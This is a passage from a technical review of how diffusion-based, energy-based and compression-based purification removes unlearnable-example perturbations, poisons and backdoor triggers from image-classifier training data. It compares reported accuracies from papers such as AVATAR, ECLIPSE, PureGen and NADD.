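When Liu and Wei let the random numbers vary, the same distance grew from 1.00 to 3.28. The purifier's own randomness had about 170 times as much effect on the output, measured as variance, as the differences between the input images. This randomness makes it hard for an attacker to compute a perturbation that works in a test on a finished classifier. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that took DiffPure into account. Liu and Wei cite later evaluations that found about 46% accuracy, and 16.8% when the attacker knew the random numbers. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes further and concludes that these models are robust because of randomness and cannot purify perturbations.

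That conclusion seems too strong, given the shrinkage Liu and Wei measured with randomness held fixed. Still, good results on classifiers that are already trained are weak evidence that purification has removed a perturbation. Randomness also helps less in training data than those results suggest, because the purifier's random changes, like plain noise, tend to average out over a class, leaving the residue that the images share.

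### When the denoiser has learned from perturbed images

What a denoiser removes may depend on the images it was trained on. *DataElixir* (2023), a method for cleaning backdoored datasets, relies on this dependence. Its diffusion model has learned the distribution of harmless images, so after noise is added, it can restore their features but not the trigger's. This argument fails if the trigger appeared many times in the diffusion model's training data.

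The bell-curve formula gives an estimate of how large the effect could be. Suppose that a trainer has no clean images and trains the denoiser on the perturbed collection itself, and that a full-budget pattern appears in every image of one class out of ten and in no others. Because only some images contain the pattern, it adds about 0.27 to the variance along its direction. If natural images have a standard deviation of 0.05 in that direction, the surviving fraction rises from 8% to about 90%. If the perturbations instead differed from image to image, with their variance spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, the surviving fraction would rise only to about 11%. A shared pattern is therefore the greater danger, as it was with plain noise.

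In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested two purifiers trained on perturbed data. One was a diffusion model. The other was an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks and changes the image step by step to improve the score. They added perturbations from Narcissus, a backdoor attack that computes a faint pattern for each target class, to all classes of the purifiers' training data. They then used each purifier to clean a CIFAR-10 training set that carried the backdoor. The table gives the average percentage of inputs on which the backdoor worked after cleaning.

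| Purifier's training images | Diffusion, backdoor at 8/255 | Diffusion, backdoor at 16/255 | Energy-based, backdoor at 8/255 | Energy-based, backdoor at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 2.62 | 4.61 | 1.60 | 8.73 |
| Perturbed at 8/255 | 1.65 | 4.79 | 1.55 | 5.35 |
| Perturbed at 16/255 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 1.28 | 17.73 |

The expected failure appears only in the last column, where the attack's success rate doubles to 17.73% when both the purifier's and the classifier's training images carry perturbations at 16/255. For the worst class, it rises from 23% to 44%. The diffusion purifier does not have this weakness, although the simple formula predicts it would. Bhat and colleagues take this as a sign that generative models can learn the underlying clean distribution from perturbed images. However, with a backdoor at 16/255, the classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 90.31% to 83.74%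 as the perturbations in the diffusion purifier's training data grew stronger.

The test covers only one backdoor, and backdoors are fairly easy for purification to defeat. A backdoor works only if the network still learns to react to the trigger from the cleaned images, so purification can succeed by distorting the pattern without erasing it. Unlearnable examples need only some consistent difference between classes, which a distorted pattern may still provide. The result therefore doesn't show that a trainer can safely train a denoiser on a collection whose owner has perturbed every image.

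A purifier can instead be trained on clean images from elsewhere. Bhat and colleagues trained purifiers on increasingly unrelated pictures, including sets of flowers and faces, and then used them to clean CIFAR-10. The backdoor remained largely ineffective, but classification accuracy fell, and it fell more for the diffusion purifier than for the energy-based one. A diffusion model fills in detail that the noise destroyed, so a model trained on unrelated images fills in the wrong detail. Someone may also have tampered with a ready-made purifier. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) describes diffusion models that purify most images normally but let inputs with a certain trigger mislead the classifier.

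### Weak and strong purification

A small t* preserves the picture but may leave much of the perturbation. In the bell-curve formula, raising the noise level s lowers the surviving fraction of every pattern, including genuine features. Fine detail disappears first, and the denoiser replaces it with detail typical of its training images.

Nie and colleagues observed this trade-off in classifiers that had already been trained. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy under one adaptive attack from 77.43% to 81.40%, but reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.03% to 89.02%. They used much stronger purification for portraits perturbed by up to 16/255. Raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points for a classifier that recognises smiles, but by only 0.1 points for one that recognises glasses. How much a dataset can be purified without harming training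 therefore depends on which details the model needs to learn. Nie and colleagues also found that the best t* was different for each of three types of perturbation, and someone training a model usually doesn't know which type is present.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "purification error" for cases where purification turns an image into a member of another class. In a training set, such an image would keep its original label, which would now be wrong. Purification can also remove detail without changing the class. In a photograph of a panda, DiffPure-style purification preserves a bamboo stick poorly at a noise level of 4 and loses the panda's recognisable shape at 16.

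Bhat and colleagues choose the strength by finding the point at which a purified image is closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. Their diffusion model reaches this point after 75 steps. This can happen even if the image has moved away from both, so it does not contradict Liu and Wei's finding that the distance to the original grows. A trainer has no clean versions of scraped files to compare against, so they have to calibrate the purifier on images perturbed for that purpose. Bhat and colleagues also trained their diffusion model on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise steps, which made it better at removing poisons but worse at generating images from scratch.

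*ADBM* (2024) also treats DiffPure's use of general-purpose generators as a weakness. Diffusion models learn to remove noise added to clean images, but in purification they receive perturbed images with noise added, which follow a different distribution. Adding more noise reduces the difference but degrades the picture.

### NADD and the risk of rebuilding the perturbation

One way to use more noise without losing the picture is to guide denoising with the input. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes an earlier method of this kind, GDMP, which purifies an image four times in a row and steers each denoising step with a noisy copy of the input. Nguyen and colleagues object that the input contains the perturbation, so steering towards it can restore what the noise was meant to remove.

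Their own method, NADD, adds noise with a standard deviation of up to 16 and steers towards a point near the input instead of the input itself. It draws a random vector u, whose length lies between a minimum and a maximum, and uses $x_a + u$ as the target. The possible targets form a ring around the input. If $D_i$ is the image that the denoiser alone would produce at step i, NADD continues with the weighted average

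$$\hat x_i = (1-w_i)\,D_i + w_i\,(x_a+u)$$

The weight $w_i$ starts large and shrinks as the noise level falls. Below a chosen noise level, the weight is zero and the denoiser alone finishes the image. NADD can also add a little fresh noise at each step.

The final phase, which runs without steering, seems to matter most. When Nguyen and colleagues left the steering on throughout, accuracy on perturbed images was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the perturbation. Switching it off at a noise level between 0.4 and 0.6 improved accuracy greatly. The ring example shows why the random vector cannot remove the perturbation on its own. In 3,072 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a component of only about 0.02 along any given pattern, so the target $x_a + u$ still contains almost the whole perturbation.

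With suitable weights, the accompanying theorem guarantees with high probability that the image stays within the ring's outer edge. Its guarantee that the image keeps a minimum distance from the perturbed input is very weak. For about 38 steps, this holds with a probability of at least 0.5%, and only for distances below about 0.005. The evidence that NADD removes perturbations is therefore experimental.

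Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD reaches 59.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong adaptive attack, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure, with almost identical accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, NADD reaches 44.23%, about two points above the best earlier purifier. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture and DiffPure takes 4.13, so one GPU would need about 12 days to clean a million pictures with NADD and 48 days with DiffPure. All the accuracy figures were measured on classifiers that had already been trained. For training data, steering carries an extra risk if it rebuilds even a small part of a shared pattern.

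### Magnitude and phase across frequencies

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared clean images with adversarial ones and found that the perturbations disturbed both magnitude and phase more at higher frequencies.

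Gaussian noise has no such preference, because it adds the same average power at every frequency. Pei and colleagues show that the forward process disturbs magnitude and phase everywhere, and more so as t grows. For phase, their approximate formula is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/\mathrm{SNR}^2}}-1$$

where SNR is the magnitude of the image's wave divided by that of the noise at the same frequency, after the forward step has scaled both. A wave ten times as strong as the noise shifts by about 4 degrees, and one twice as strong by about 23 degrees. The formula breaks down when the noise is as strong as the wave. In natural images, low frequencies are usually much stronger than high ones. So although noise reaches every frequency, the coarse layout keeps its phase far longer than fine texture does, and the denoiser mostly has to reinvent the texture.

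Pei and colleagues consider the damage to low frequencies unnecessary, and their method, FreqPure, repairs it during denoising. At each step, it takes the denoiser's current estimate of the clean image and replaces the low-frequency magnitudes with those of the input. It keeps the estimate's low-frequency phases within a fixed range of the input's rather than copying them, because adversarial perturbations affect phase at every frequency. The high frequencies come from the denoiser alone.

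This design suits perturbations that are mainly fine texture, but not the smooth patches of colour found in some unlearnable data. Those patches are low-frequency signals, and FreqPure would copy their magnitudes from the input to the output. Ordinary DiffPure probably has trouble with them too, because natural images vary greatly at low frequencies, so v in the bell-curve formula is large there and most of a smooth pattern survives. Nie and colleagues note a related limitation, that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. Perturbers can also choose where to put their changes. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes using gradient descent to compute perturbations directly in the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels.

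### Langevin dynamics, the energy-based alternative

An energy-based model assigns each image x a number G(x), its energy, which is low for images like those in its training set and high for unusual ones. Bhat and colleagues found that poisoned images had clearly higher energy than clean ones. To purify an image, they repeat the update

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla G(x_k) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;z_k$$

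where η is the step size and $z_k$ is new Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise keeps it from settling in the nearest dip. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. It starts from the perturbed image itself, without a large dose of noise at the beginning, so the number of steps plays the part that t* plays in DiffPure. Too few steps leave the perturbation in place. If the process ran indefinitely, it would forget its starting point and drift to some other natural-looking image. Bhat and colleagues stop after 150 steps in their standard setting, and find that the result stays closer to the original than the output of their diffusion model does as the number of steps grows.

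A diffusion model can also be used to run Langevin dynamics, since its score at t = 0 points towards lower energy. Nie and colleagues tried this with an extra term that pulls the image back towards the perturbed input. The weakest of the six pulls they tested worked best, which fits the finding that steering towards the input can restore the perturbation. They suspect that this version is also limited by its reliance on the score for noise-free images, which may be unreliable for a perturbed input. DiffPure uses scores learned at many noise levels.

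## Results on poisoned data for image classifiers

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, describe what they believe is the first use of a diffusion model against unlearnable examples. Their method, AVATAR, applies DiffPure's noising and denoising once to the whole perturbed training set, and a classifier then trains on the output as usual. This shows whether any remaining perturbation still spoils training, which tests on already trained classifiers do not show.

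AVATAR was tested against seven perturbations on CIFAR-10 and compared with JPEG compression and greyscale conversion, which Liu, Zhao and Larson had proposed in *Image Shortcut Squeezing* as countermeasures that need little computation. The figures are a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five runs.

| Perturbation in the training set | No cleaning | Greyscale | JPEG | AVATAR |
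|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.50 | 92.89 | 84.99 | 90.16 |
| Error-minimising | 24.85 | 92.09 | 84.65 | 90.95 |
| Error-minimising, built to resist adversarial training | 20.50 | 75.84 | 83.66 | 88.49 |
| Adversarial examples from a fully trained model | 7.86 | 9.57 | 83.44 | 90.71 |
| Autoregressive (regular fine texture) | 12.09 | 35.88 | 85.03 | 91.57 |
| Coloured patches | 10.82 | 57.13 | 69.03 | 85.69 |
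| DeepConfuse | 15.75 | 83.30 | 82.87 | 89.43 |
| Neural tangent | 11.49 | 63.21 | 79.26 | 87.95 |

The coloured patches come from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), which shows that patterns a linear classifier can separate are enough to spoil training. DeepConfuse trains a second network to produce the perturbations, and the neural tangent method replaces the stand-in model with an approximation to a very wide network.

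As with plain noise, the first row gives the fair upper limit for each method. AVATAR comes within 2.3 points of its limit for every perturbation except the patches, where it falls 4.5 points short. So for perturbations not designed to survive diffusion, most of the remaining loss comes from detail that the purifier erased. Three results are slightly above the limit. Leftover perturbation can't explain this, and the reason is unclear.

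### Which perturbations yield to JPEG and greyscale

Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel with one weighted average. If a perturbation raises the red value and lowers the blue one, much of the change cancels. Error-minimising perturbations tend to form smooth patches of colour, and greyscale removes nearly all of their effect while lowering accuracy on unperturbed images by less than two percentage points. It does almost nothing against adversarial examples from a fully trained model, which vary in brightness from pixel to pixel.

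JPEG divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block as a sum of waves. It then rounds the strength of each wave, more coarsely for finer waves, so many weak fine patterns disappear. It also stores colour less precisely than brightness, which probably explains why it works on error-minimising perturbations too. JPEG is least effective against the patches. A patch that fills a block belongs to the lowest frequencies, which JPEG preserves best.

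JPEG scores lower than AVATAR in almost every row, but its accuracy is limited to 84.99%. For five of the seven perturbations, it comes within about two points of that limit. It removes those five about as completely as diffusion does, and scores lower on them because it discards more of the image.

A trainer who knew that the perturbations were error-minimising would do best with greyscale. Without that knowledge, worst-case accuracy matters more: 9.57% for greyscale, 69.03% for JPEG and 85.69% for AVATAR. Someone with a few clean labelled images could also try several methods and keep the best. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023) object in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* that this means training a separate model for each method. They also tested bit-depth reduction, the third operation in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, which allows fewer brightness levels. It recovered only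 36.5% to 66.2% accuracy on three perturbations.

Small differences between papers mean little here. For greyscale conversion on the error-minimising perturbations built to resist adversarial training, Jiang and colleagues report 92.8% accuracy, Dolatabadi and colleagues report 75.84%, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report 65.29% in *ECLIPSE*. The operation and the dataset are nominally the same, so the differences presumably come from how each team generated the perturbations and trained its classifiers.

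### Where the denoiser's training images come from

AVATAR's main results on CIFAR-10 use a denoiser trained on the clean originals of the images it has to denoise. A trainer who had those originals would not need to denoise the perturbed versions. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore trained another denoiser on images that did not overlap with the perturbed ones, and found no difference in the final accuracy.

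They also tested denoisers trained on other datasets. A published model trained on ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels gave between 82.97% and 90.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10, at most 2.7 points below the matching denoiser. On CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it did slightly better than the matching denoiser for every perturbation except the patches. This is the most practical result, since anyone can download such a model. A denoiser trained on CIFAR-100 gave 79.52% to 88.59% on CIFAR-10, and one trained on ten ImageNet classes gave 75.91% to 84.88%.

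Cleaning works much less well if the denoiser learned from perturbed images. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 images that all carried adversarial-example perturbations. When it cleaned a training set with the same kind of perturbation, accuracy reached only 35.09%, compared with 60% to 76% for the other six kinds. The bell-curve formula predicts this pattern, because a denoiser treats whatever is common in its training images as picture content. The scores for the other six kinds were also lower than with a denoiser trained on clean images, which suggests that this denoiser was worse in general. Bhat and colleagues found little such harm with a diffusion purifier and the Narcissus backdoor, but that result does not carry over to unlearnable examples.

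Jiang and colleagues assume that the trainer can collect some similar images that are unprotected and unlabelled. Their method, joint-conditional diffusion purification, adds a small amount of noise, denoises, and repeats the cycle several times. At each denoising step it computes two distances between the current image and an equally noisy copy of the perturbed one. The first is the average squared difference between pixels. The second compares a neural network's responses to the two images, which roughly measures how different they would look to a person. The gradients of both distances pull the result towards the perturbed image.

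Jiang and colleagues added a pull towards the input, which raised accuracy from 91.9% to 93.1% with error-minimising perturbations on CIFAR-10, although such a pull risks restoring the perturbation, as Nguyen and colleagues warned. Jiang and colleagues also applied the method to contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture. On CIFAR-10 images perturbed against this kind of training, the method raised accuracy from 44.9% to 86.6%, compared with 90.4% for unperturbed data.

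The next table gives accuracy ranges for AVATAR, joint-conditional purification and ECLIPSE, which adds greyscale and light noise after the diffusion step. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the perturbations tested, so the perturbation at either end may be different before and after cleaning.

| Method and dataset | Denoiser's training images | No cleaning | After cleaning | Unperturbed, uncleaned |
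|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVATAR, CIFAR-10 | Clean CIFAR-10 | 7.86–24.85 | 85.69–91.57 | 94.50 |
| AVATAR, CIFAR-100 | Clean CIFAR-100 | 1.32–14.10 | 58.52–65.73 | 75.01 |
| AVATAR, SVHN | Clean SVHN | 6.76–65.97 | 83.82–94.13 | 96.29 |
| AVATAR, 100 ImageNet classes | ImageNet | 1.78–74.74 | 39.79–76.52 | 80.05 |
| Joint-conditional, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 test images | 7.8–21.2 | 90.8–94.0 | 95.3 |
| Joint-conditional, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 test images | 4.0–14.8 | 65.3–70.9 | 78.8 |
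| Joint-conditional, SVHN | 26,032 test images | 7.3–41.0 | 89.9–94.9 | 96.2 |
| ECLIPSE, CIFAR-10 | 4% of clean images | 9.01–86.64 | 77.20–87.32 | 94.95 |
| ECLIPSE, ImageNet | 1.5% of clean images | 25.7–51.3 | 58.9–61.9 | 72.1 |

Joint-conditional purification gives the highest accuracy, but the comparison favours it because Jiang and colleagues trained the denoiser on the dataset's test images, without their labels, and then tested the classifier on those same images. A denoiser fills in detail typical of the images it was trained on, so the cleaned training set may resemble the test set more than it should. The effect seems modest. When they trained the denoiser on CIFAR-100 instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.1% to 92.1% for error-minimising perturbations and from 92.4% to 89.1% for the patches. Even a denoiser trained on house numbers gave 89.3% and 85.6%, respectively.

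The other advantage is on the patches, where Jiang and colleagues report 92.4% and quote 85.7% for AVATAR. They limited the length of each patch perturbation to 1.0. Dolatabadi and colleagues used the default settings from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, which give a length of about 1.30 for CIFAR-10. AVATAR was therefore apparently tested against a stronger perturbation, and the difference of almost seven points overstates the newer method's advantage.

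### ECLIPSE and the cost of a small denoiser

Wang and colleagues assume a more restricted trainer, who has no ready-made diffusion model and, for CIFAR-10, only 2,000 clean images of the right kind. They train a denoiser from scratch on those images, each repeated several times, and use it to purify the perturbed set. They then convert a random 40% of the images to greyscale and add light Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.05) to every image.

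Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18.

| Cleaning steps | Error-minimising | Coloured patches | Ensemble adversarial examples | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.58 | 24.48 | 9.01 | 10.59 |
| Diffusion only | 27.45 | 39.93 | 44.97 | 83.98 |
| Light noise only | 20.43 | 27.11 | 11.93 | 33.14 |
| Diffusion and light noise | 61.30 | 68.70 | 84.07 | 87.59 |
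| All three | 82.80 | 84.58 | 82.85 | 87.32 |

A perturber computes ensemble adversarial examples against several saved versions of one model. Diffusion alone leaves a residue that, according to Wang and colleagues, looks like genuine image features. Light noise does almost nothing to the original perturbation, but after diffusion it removes most of this residue. The two steps together remove far more than either alone, so a trainer who tests a cleaning step by itself can underrate it.

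Smooth colour perturbations need greyscale conversion as well as denoising, which agrees with the earlier calculation that a denoiser tends to preserve smooth patterns. But AVATAR reached 90.95% accuracy on error-minimising perturbations with diffusion alone, while ECLIPSE's small denoiser reached only 27.45%. The size of the denoiser's training set is one obvious difference, and the amount of noise may be another. ECLIPSE uses a schedule that adds noise more slowly at first. AVATAR uses 200 steps instead of its usual 100 with a model that has such a schedule, but ECLIPSE uses only 100.

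This matters for the claim that ECLIPSE greatly outperforms AVATAR. The AVATAR results that Wang and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 are identical to those for their own diffusion step, so they apparently ran AVATAR with the small denoiser. Their comparison is fair for someone who has only 2,000 suitable images and can't obtain a general model. The results with the ImageNet denoiser make that situation seem unlikely for ordinary photographs, but it could arise with more specialised pictures, such as medical scans.

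ECLIPSE lowers accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 90.43%. AVATAR lowers it by about the same amount, while JPEG lowers it to 85.23%. On ImageNet images, ECLIPSE and JPEG perform nearly the same, with a ResNet-18 averaging 62.1% and 61.9% respectively over three perturbations and the unperturbed set. JPEG is a strong choice there because it needs no clean images, no denoiser and hardly any computing time.

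Cleaning can also lower accuracy. One perturbation designed to disrupt adversarial training barely affected ordinary training, which reached 86.64% accuracy without cleaning. ECLIPSE lowered this to 77.20%. On 100 ImageNet classes, AVATAR caused a smaller drop, from 74.74% to 71.08%, with the weak neural tangent perturbations.

### Stronger perturbations and larger pictures

Purification leaves more of the damage in place on other datasets than on CIFAR-10, where unlearnable examples look almost harmless afterwards. On 100 ImageNet classes, AVATAR raised accuracy from 13.28% to only 39.79% against the error-minimising perturbations built to resist adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy after AVATAR stayed 9 to 17 points below ordinary accuracy for every perturbation. Without results for unperturbed images cleaned in the same way, it is hard to tell how much of that loss comes from leftover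 perturbation and how much from missing detail. Classifying images into 100 classes probably depends more on fine distinctions that a purifier can erase.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested face recognition, which is closer to the case of someone trying to keep their photos out of a database. They perturbed all the training photos of 50 of the 10,572 people by up to 16/255, then cleaned the photos with a denoiser trained on a separate set of celebrity portraits. Recognition of the 50 people recovered for three of the four kinds of perturbation, but not for the coloured patches. The patches were plainly visible at this strength, and the denoiser worked at a different image size from the photos, so either could explain the failure.

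They argue that perturbers face a conflict, because surviving purification requires larger perturbations and larger perturbations ruin the picture. They support this with a theorem in which the noise needed depends on the logarithm of

$$2\|\delta\|^2 + 4d$$

where δ is the perturbation and d is the number of pixel values. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1 and a budget of 8/255, the first term is at most about 0.2% of the second. Doubling the budget therefore hardly changes the amount of noise that the theorem requires. The visible patches are better evidence for the conflict than the theorem is, and even they do not show that every perturbation strong enough to survive must be visible. A perturbation could survive through its shape instead of its size. ECLIPSE's designers acknowledge that their method works less well against perturbations made by filtering the image, such as CUDA's class-specific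 blurs, which have no fixed pixel budget.

### Targeted poisons and backdoors

Plain noise stopped gradient-matching poisons in the friendly-noise experiment, but denoising might do so with less loss of accuracy. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) tested denoising against seven attacks in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*. The attacker could change at most 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, by up to 16/255, and each attack had 100 targets. The entries below give the attack's success rate at each noise level σ, with ordinary test accuracy in brackets.

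| Attack | No denoising | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 100 (93.5) | 0 (93.3) | 0 (92.7) | 1 (90.8) |
| Gradient matching | 65 (92.3) | 9 (86.5) | 3 (71.9) | 9 (46.0) |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor | 35 (92.4) | 17 (86.1) | 8 (73.0) | 9.5 (47.0) |

Bullseye Polytope is an attack on transfer learning. The attacker perturbs images so that they surround the target image in a pretrained network's internal representation, and the trainer then fine-tunes the network on them. Light denoising defeats this attack and barely reduces accuracy. The network learned to interpret images before the trainer denoised any, and small errors in the denoised images do not undo that.

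The other two attacks target networks trained from scratch, where denoising reduces accuracy much more. At σ = 0.25, gradient matching almost always fails, but the network's error rate on ordinary images also rises by about 20 percentage points. The higher success rates at σ = 0.5 can result from ordinary errors, even if the poison is no more effective. A network with 46% accuracy is wrong 54% of the time, and if it spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes, it will give any particular wrong answer 6% of the time.

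AVATAR adds more noise than Hong and colleagues do at σ = 0.1, but it lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with 5.8 for their method. This is probably because Hong and colleagues run the diffusion model once per image. A single estimate tends to be a blurred average of the possible originals, whereas denoising in many small steps fills in plausible texture. Hong and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. At σ = 0.25, this raised accuracy on the gradient-matching data from 71.9% to 79.0%, and no attacks succeeded.

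In the same tests, friendly noise did slightly better than denoising at σ = 0.1 for networks trained from scratch. With friendly noise, gradient matching succeeded 8% of the time and network accuracy was 87.6%, while Sleeper Agent succeeded 14% of the time and accuracy was 87.4%. Denoising was clearly better against Bullseye Polytope, because friendly noise reduced accuracy more and the attack still succeeded 10% of the time. With ordinary adversarial training, that attack succeeded 96% of the time.

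Weak denoising can make a backdoor attack succeed more often than no denoising. When Hong and colleagues limited the total length of each perturbation instead of the change to any one pixel value, Sleeper Agent succeeded 40.5% of the time without denoising, 66.5% at σ = 0.1 and 19.5% at σ = 0.25. They do not report such a rise for the version with a pixel limit.

Bhat and colleagues tested PureGen's two purifiers, an energy-based model and a diffusion model, against gradient matching and the Narcissus backdoor, with 1% of the training images poisoned. After purification, Narcissus at 8/255 worked on less than 3% of inputs. The energy-based model keeps more ordinary accuracy when perturbations are small, and the diffusion model works better against large ones. Each step of the energy-based model is much faster, but it normally takes twice as many steps. Bhat and colleagues also tested JPEG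 compression as a simple baseline, and it often beat the best earlier defences against poisons.

The newer *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) replaces repeated denoising with a single pass through a network that encodes an image as entries from a finite codebook and rebuilds it from them. A perturbation too small to change the network's choice of entries disappears completely. The paper reports poison success between 0% and 1.64%, clean accuracy between 91% and 95%, and processing 50 times as fast as diffusion. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that matching PureGen's success rates may no longer require as much computing time. They provide little evidence about unlearnable examples, because the network could preserve a small difference between classes by consistently choosing different entries for them.

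### How far the certificate reaches

Hong and colleagues also extend the guarantee from randomised smoothing to denoised training data. They train many models and let them vote, much as Weber and colleagues did, but denoise each noisy copy of the training set before training. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser receives only the noisy copy and adds no further information about the perturbation. Denoising helps because the models train on more natural-looking images and so vote more consistently.

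Training 10,000 CIFAR-10 models took about 1.7 days on one graphics processor, at 15 seconds per model. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise. Weber and colleagues' smoothed models, which used noise alone in a different set-up, reached only 57% on CIFAR-10, so denoising makes certified training more practical.

The guarantee still covers only very small perturbations. Even if all 10,000 models agreed, the certified radius would be only about 3.2σ at an error rate of 0.1%, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. Changing every value in a single CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 produces a perturbation of length 3.5, which already exceeds that radius, and the attacks changed up to 500 images.

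Hong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Attacks fail even at perturbation sizes where their method certifies nothing, so either current attacks use their perturbation budget poorly or a better analysis could prove more. If the attacks are using it poorly, a stronger poison might defeat the same denoiser. The low success rates in the table apply only to the attacks tested, and most were measured on one model or an ensemble of four, far fewer than the vote needs. The certificate also excludes backdoors, since it assumes that nobody alters the input after training.

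### Visible triggers and triggers made for compression

Most of the backdoors in these tests use faint perturbations, but a saboteur could instead use a large, obvious trigger, such as a bright square in a corner. The calculations for diffusion purification suggest that such a trigger would often survive, because the noise hides it even less than it hides a faint pattern, and a coloured square is a plausible part of a photograph. The face-recognition test offers some support, since visible patches were the only perturbation that AVATAR failed to overcome. But those patches were unlearnable examples, not backdoor triggers, and there is little direct evidence on large triggers. If the collection is small enough to inspect by hand, a person might notice large triggers, which makes purification less necessary.

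Invisible triggers can also be made to survive compression. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that earlier invisible triggers fail when images are compressed, and introduces one that is created by compression. The saboteur compresses the poisoned images with a map that gives some regions higher quality than others, while ordinary images are compressed uniformly. A network can learn to recognise the resulting pattern. This trigger survives another round of JPEG much better than older ones do, although its success depends on the new quality setting and on the map. Good results for JPEG against existing poisons therefore don't show that it would work against a saboteur who expects it.

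### When only part of the data is perturbed

Cleaning matters much less if enough of the dataset is already clean. In a January 2026 study of perturbation-induced linearization, Liu, Chen and Zhang trained a model on only the clean 40% of a dataset, and it reached 88.56% accuracy. Adding the perturbed 60% barely improved accuracy but did not reduce it. Huang and colleagues found the same in a similar test.

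Their ResNet-18 reached 92.11% accuracy when every image was clean, so even perfect restoration of the perturbed 60% could add only about 3.5 points. In separate experiments, AVATAR and ECLIPSE lowered accuracy by more than four points when applied to unperturbed CIFAR-10. A trainer who can't tell which images are perturbed and purifies them all might therefore get a worse model than by doing nothing. The possible gain is larger when fewer images are clean. It was about ten points in Huang and colleagues' test, where 20% were clean.

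Purifying only some of the images could avoid some of the drawbacks. Bhat and colleagues rank images by energy and purify only a chosen share with the highest values. This works to the extent that perturbed images have higher energy than clean ones, as the poisoned images in their experiments did. A trainer who knows that one source is clean can also exempt it without ranking its images.

The perturbed share of the whole dataset can be misleading, though. In both face-recognition tests, fifty people perturbed all of their own training photos. A trainer who wants to recognise them has to clean those photos, however many clean photos of other people the dataset contains. Targeted poisons need only a few perturbed images, so a mostly clean dataset does not protect against them.

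## Removers trained on the perturbation itself

DiffPure and AVATAR learn only from clean images and remove whatever looks unlike them. A perturbation that resembles ordinary picture content can therefore survive, as smooth patches of colour partly do. A trainer who has examples of the perturbation, or can make some, has another option, which is to train a remover that estimates the perturbation and takes it out. If x is the clean image, d the perturbation and $\hat d$ the estimate, subtraction leaves

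$$x + d - \hat d = x + (d-\hat d)$$

After removal, only the error in the remover's estimate of the perturbation remains, however natural the perturbation looks. The result therefore depends on how well the remover can predict the perturbation from the information the trainer has. D-VAE uses class labels, BridgePure uses pairs of images before and after protection, and LightShed uses the output of known protection tools.

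### D-VAE: separating a class pattern from the picture

Yu and colleagues designed a remover that trains on the perturbed images themselves and needs no clean ones. It builds on the variational autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over a small set of numbers, z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from one random draw of z. Training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of z and a standard normal distribution. This penalty, called the rate, limits how much information z can carry, so the reconstruction always loses some of the information in the image.

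The reconstruction turned out to lose perturbations more readily than useful content. When Yu and colleagues matched the autoencoder and JPEG for overall reconstruction error, classifiers trained on the autoencoder's output were more accurate. Their explanation uses the ratio r for a feature that differs between two classes: half the distance between the class averages, divided by the standard deviation within a class. Once the feature is rescaled to mean zero and variance one, its divergence from the standard bell curve satisfies

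$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\;\le\; D_{KL}\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)$$

In the made-up example from the discussion of noise, the genuine feature has r = 1 and a divergence of at most 0.35, while the planted one has r = 20 and a divergence between 2.3 and 3.0. A tight limit on the rate can leave the genuine feature unchanged but must make the planted one less distinct.

Less distinct does not mean gone. If the limit reduced r from 20 to 3, the planted feature would still identify the class of about 99.9% of images. D-VAE therefore has a second decoder, which tries to isolate the pattern that the first decoder leaves out. The whole network minimises

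$$\sum_{x,y}\;\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\|(x-\hat x)-\hat p\|_2^2+\lambda\max\big(D_{KL}(z\,\|\,N(0,I)),\,K\big)$$

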